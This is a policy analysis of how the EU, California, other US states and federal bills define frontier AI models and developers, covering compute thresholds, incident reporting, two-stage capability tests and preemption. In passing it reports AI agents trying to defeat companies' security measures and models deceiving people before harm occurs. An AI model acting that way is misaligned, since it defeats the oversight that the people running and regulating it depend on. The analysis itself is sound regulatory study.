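Governments could align their definitions loosely by agreeing on vocabulary, which would mostly save companies paperwork. Tighter alignment, through a single legal threshold, would change which systems the law covers.

### Shared vocabulary

The mildest proposal is to leave every law as it is and help people translate between their definitions. The OECD and ISO definitions of "AI system" already help with this, because the EU, California and NIST all use closely related wording. NIST also publishes crosswalks, tables that match parts of its *AI Risk Management Framework* to parts of other documents, such as ISO/IEC 42001. A company that has documented its risk assessments for one document can use a crosswalk to find where they fit in the other.

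There is some demand for aligned definitions. After vetoing Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on frontier AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that "frontier AI", "foundation model" and similar terms confused some readers of their draft. But in a footnote they treat "foundation model" and the EU's "general-purpose AI model" as two names for the same thing, although the legal definitions differ.

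A crosswalk for the main frontier terms might look like this:

| EU term | Nearest term in California | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI model | Foundation model | A developer's intentions matter in California but not in the EU |
| Model with systemic risk | Frontier model | A leading model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations is only the first |
| Provider | Frontier developer | A bank that commissions a model and sells it under its own name is a provider but may not be a frontier developer |
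| Serious incident | Critical safety incident | A break-in that injures nobody can be the first, under the Commission's guidelines, but is rarely the second |

The last column is the most useful, but also the easiest to leave out. A manager who saw only the first two columns might conclude that a company with no frontier model under California's definition has no systemic-risk duties in Europe. Even a complete table would not close any gaps, because it would not change anyone's duties, but it could prevent mistakes, especially about "agentic AI", which the OECD and the UK's data protection regulator define differently.

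### One filing for several authorities

Under a system of recognition, each authority keeps its own definitions but accepts filings that companies have made to another authority. California's Senate Bill 53 allows this for incident reports, but only under federal rules that the state has designated. A developer that chooses to follow such a rule must tell the state, and violates the California law if it then violates the federal rule. The federal rule doesn't have to provide for reports to California, so the state might learn of an incident late or not at all.

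Bommasani and colleagues want governments to consolidate incident reports because separate processes could cause "reporting fatigue". Consolidation would also save regulators money. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency will need billions of dollars over ten years to handle compulsory cyber incident reports.

California, New York and Illinois could easily recognise one another's reports, since their lists of incidents are nearly the same. It would be harder for California and the EU to do so. The EU's list is broader in most ways, but California's includes some deception by a model before anyone is harmed, which the EU's does not name. They would have to agree on one kind of incident at a time, perhaps starting with deaths.

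Recognition also makes one authority depend on another. If a federal agency stopped enforcing a rule that California had designated, the state would have to withdraw the designation before its own rule applied again to developers that had switched to the federal one. Recognition also reduces only overlap. OpenAI didn't file the report that the EU expected on the RubyGems incident, so another regulator would have had no report to accept.

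### Definitions that update

Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the European Commission change the EU's compute threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary law. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, normally have three months to object to a delegated act.

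The July 2025 draft of California's Senate Bill 53 would have given the Attorney General a similar power to update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Under the final law, the Department of Technology instead makes yearly recommendations to the legislature.

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, reproduced by Public.Law, requires the department to consider whether "frontier model" still describes models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and to review the two definitions of developers in the same way. The department must take account of thresholds in international standards and in federal law or guidance. If Congress or a federal agency adopts a definition in a law or regulation, the department must align with it as far as the purposes of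 California's law allow. Order 14409 probably doesn't trigger this duty, since it is neither a statute nor a regulation. Its threshold is also classified, so California could hardly copy it.

The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. The California Department of Technology accepted public comments until the end of May 2026. In August, the state's register of agency reports showed no filing under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, and the department had apparently published nothing by early December.

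If the department takes "at the frontier" seriously, it may have to recommend a large change. Bommasani and colleagues named eight frontier models as of March 2025. One was Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. To use 10^26 operations in pre-training, a model of that size would need

D ≈ 10^26 ÷ (6 × 3.2 × 10^10) ≈ 5.2 × 10^14 tokens

or about 520 trillion, which is implausibly many. Another was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has said would not count as a 10^26 model. At least two of the eight would therefore fall outside the law that their report inspired.

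The department must also prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. These aims conflict because training compute meets the first two better, while capability tests meet the third better. Bommasani and colleagues show why verification matters by citing an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them. This led to widespread "null compliance", in which nobody could tell whether a silent company was exempt or breaking the law.

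Lawmakers also have to decide what an updated threshold should achieve. They would have to lower it as methods improve if they want to keep covering the same level of ability. For example, a threshold of 10^26 would fall to about 3.3 × 10^25 after a threefold gain in efficiency. If they want to cover only a few leading developers, they would have to raise it as training runs grow. Article 51(3) could support either choice because it refers both to efficiency and to reflecting the state of the art. If the EU and California chose different aims, their definitions could diverge even if both updated them every year.

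Frequent changes would make planning harder for developers, because a company could start a six-month training run below the threshold and finish above it if the threshold changed partway through. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying each change only to runs that start after it. A bigger worry is that the reviews will change very little. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect California's initial choices, including which companies the law covers, to shape its policy for years.

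### A two-stage test

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute thresholds "may function best" as a low-cost first filter. In a two-stage test, a model above a fairly low compute threshold would have to be examined for dangerous capabilities, and its developer would have the full duties only if any were found.

If crossing a compute threshold led only to an examination, lawmakers could set the threshold lower without burdening many harmless models. The EU comes close to this, but its full duties apply unless the developer wins an exception. Suppose 100 models a year exceed a threshold of 10^25 operations and 20 of them are dangerous. Good tests might identify 18 of the 20 and wrongly flag 4 of the other 80. The full duties would then apply to 22 models instead of 100, but the tests would miss two dangerous ones.

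A two-stage test in the United States would cover a leading model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations and exempt a weak 2023 model trained with 2 × 10^25. If lawmakers also restored President Biden's lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological data, examiners would review specialised DNA models that no American frontier law now covers. A distilled model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations would still be exempt unless the general threshold were also lowered.

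The second stage is harder to get right, because a developer that wants to avoid the duties has a reason to test badly. Independent examiners would help if they had full access to the model. California has begun to prepare for such work. According to the Governor, in September 2026 the state enacted Senate Bill 813, which sets up a system for organisations that verify AI safety, and Assembly Bill 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors.

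Bommasani and colleagues doubt that enough of today's risk tests are trustworthy. They also note that a developer can't change how it handled its training data if it learns only after release that a law applies. To address this timing problem, lawmakers could require security measures and incident reporting when a model passes the filter, then audits and a full safety framework if it fails the examination.

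### Baseline standards for all AI developers

California's November 2026 recommendations would make thresholds matter less by giving every AI company some duties. The state, not the companies, would set the standards. Companies would undergo independent testing while they train, develop and deploy their models, and would need verified plans for shutting the models down. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown.

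The recommendations stem from *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which California Governor Newsom issued in September after AI agents had tried to defeat companies' security measures and people had apparently tried to use AI products to make biological weapons. If "all AI companies" is taken literally, the standards would cover systems that Senate Bill 53 does not, including leading models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and products that run many agents. They would also cover a startup that builds a coding agent on another company's model.

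Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on legislation in January. It quotes supporters including Charlie Bullock of LawAI, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing. Political support for shutdown powers has grown fast. In June, CSIS reported that these powers were among the most controversial parts of Senate Bill 1047 and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included them.

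In December, a Californian bill called the Assure Act took up part of the programme. According to Washenko (2026), *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, the bill would extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development, and place outside safety auditors in major AI companies. It would therefore need a way to decide which companies are "major".

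The same difficulty affects the recommendations. If "AI company" followed the OECD's broad definition of an AI system, a three-person firm selling a spam filter would need independent safety tests. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a company's duties should be proportionate to the risk it creates, and few people would disagree in this case. But if lawmakers made the tests lighter for low-risk products, they would need to define "low-risk". A common baseline can make the threshold less important, but lawmakers would still need one to decide when the heavier duties apply.

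The proposed power to limit "recursive self-improvement" also depends on how that term is defined. The Governor describes it as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor "without human input". If a law copied those words, a company could have a researcher approve each design and argue that the limit didn't apply, even if AI had done nearly all the work. A limit based on how much of the research AI does would be harder to avoid, but also harder to measure.

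### A single federal definition

Congress could replace the state definitions with its own or add a federal definition alongside them. The main proposals differ over which to do.

| Proposal | Whom it would cover and how | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft | Frontier models, using the states' threshold of 10^26 operations | Would override them for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Developers in tiers, by compute, revenue and spending; audits and incident reports | Would set uniform national standards |
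| FRONTIER Act, revised | Advanced AI; evaluations and a power to block dangerous models | Would leave stronger laws in place |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced AI; approval before release | Would leave stronger laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Advanced AI; government evaluators inside companies | Would leave stronger laws in place |

The three-year override comes from Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This June report covers a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, apparently the Great American AI Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules. By December, Trahan's revised version no longer overrode stronger state laws, and the MONITOR Act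 and the SAFE AI Act did not override them either. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this change "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

The word "advanced" would matter most in the MONITOR Act. Under a reporting law, a company whose model only just meets the definition has to write documents, but under the MONITOR Act it couldn't release the model until a regulator approved it. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards, so a mistake in its definition would probably do less harm. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, so companies would have good reason to dispute its definitions.

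If Congress set a threshold of 10^26 operations and barred states from setting lower ones, companies would have one rule to follow, but no American frontier law could cover a leading model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations while the ban lasted. If Congress instead made 10^26 a minimum standard, California could still lower its own threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic recommends. Even so, the federal standard would create some pressure for uniformity, because California's Department of Technology would have to align its recommendations with it where possible.

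The White House has asked Congress to override state laws. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). CSIS takes a middle position. It thinks that because states have already tried several approaches, their laws could serve as a blueprint for a federal law that reduces the cost of complying with many different rules.

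The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to ask CAISI, the testing centre at NIST, to write a single definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. CAISI would consult the private sector, including the companies the definition would cover, so it would need the staff and authority to disagree with them.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Meanwhile, federal officials are acting without a statute. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, so companies already need to know whom the government means by "frontier developers".

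### Why definitions may reasonably differ

Rules have different purposes, so the definitions used to apply them may need to differ, although all these proposals assume that such differences are a problem. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to start from what they want to achieve. A law meant to protect startups can set its scope by revenue, one meant to prevent misuse can use tests of dangerous abilities, and one concerned with widespread disruption can use the number of users.

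Other fields of law also use different thresholds for different purposes. US labour law exempts some businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from keeping certain records, while some banking rules apply only to banks with at least $250 billion in assets. The two laws don't need a common definition of a large business. One law may also need several thresholds for the same quantity. Under the US Clean Air Act, some kinds of plant need a permit if they can emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year, and others only if they can emit 250. A lower compute threshold for biological models would follow the same logic.

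The right definition also depends on the consequences of a mistake. A broad definition makes sense if covering a harmless model means one extra report, but the definition should be narrower or easier to contest if it means months of waiting for a licence. A country might therefore want two definitions of a frontier model, one for reporting and another for licensing.

Finally, having different definitions can limit the harm if one regulator sets its threshold too high. If the EU had also chosen 10^26, no frontier law on either side of the Atlantic would cover a leading model at 6 × 10^25. The EU's lower threshold means the developer has to assess the model's risks before selling it there, which also benefits Americans who use the same model. This protection depends on the developer selling in Europe.

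These are good arguments for some of the differences between today's definitions, but not for those that result from drafting accidents or from measuring the same thing in incompatible ways.

| Difference | Do different purposes justify it? |
|---|---|
| Order 14409 considers only cyber skills, while the EU considers general capabilities | Yes. The order is meant to help defenders prepare for new hacking tools, and the Act covers many other harms |
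| The EU covers large-scale manipulation, but California does not | Yes, as a political choice about which harms to prevent |
| California's heavier duties depend on revenue, but the EU's do not | Mostly. California wanted to protect startups, though a small company can have a dangerous model |
| The threshold is 10^25 in the EU and 10^26 in the states | Partly. The EU can start lower because developers can contest the result, but that doesn't explain why the states should miss leading models |
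| The EU has rules for counting computation used to generate training data, but California's law doesn't mention it | No |
| New York allows 72 hours to report nearly the same incidents for which California usually allows 15 days | No |
| Illinois omits the words "the person has used" from its definition of a frontier developer | Probably not |
| The OECD and the UK regulator use "agentic AI" for different things | No. They could use different terms |

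The difference between the 10^25 and 10^26 compute thresholds is the hardest to judge. The higher threshold exempts some of the best models of large companies, and it does little more to protect small companies from Senate Bill 53's heaviest duties, which the revenue test already limits. Someone could defend 10^26 as a way to limit the law to a few companies, which was a reasonable aim when only the largest training runs produced the most capable models.

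Governments could remove several of the unjustified differences without agreeing on a threshold. If they adopted one method of counting operations, with the same rules for generated data and reinforcement learning, a developer could calculate one figure for each model and compare it with every law's threshold. The Commission has already published a method, and California's Department of Technology could recommend a compatible one in its first report.
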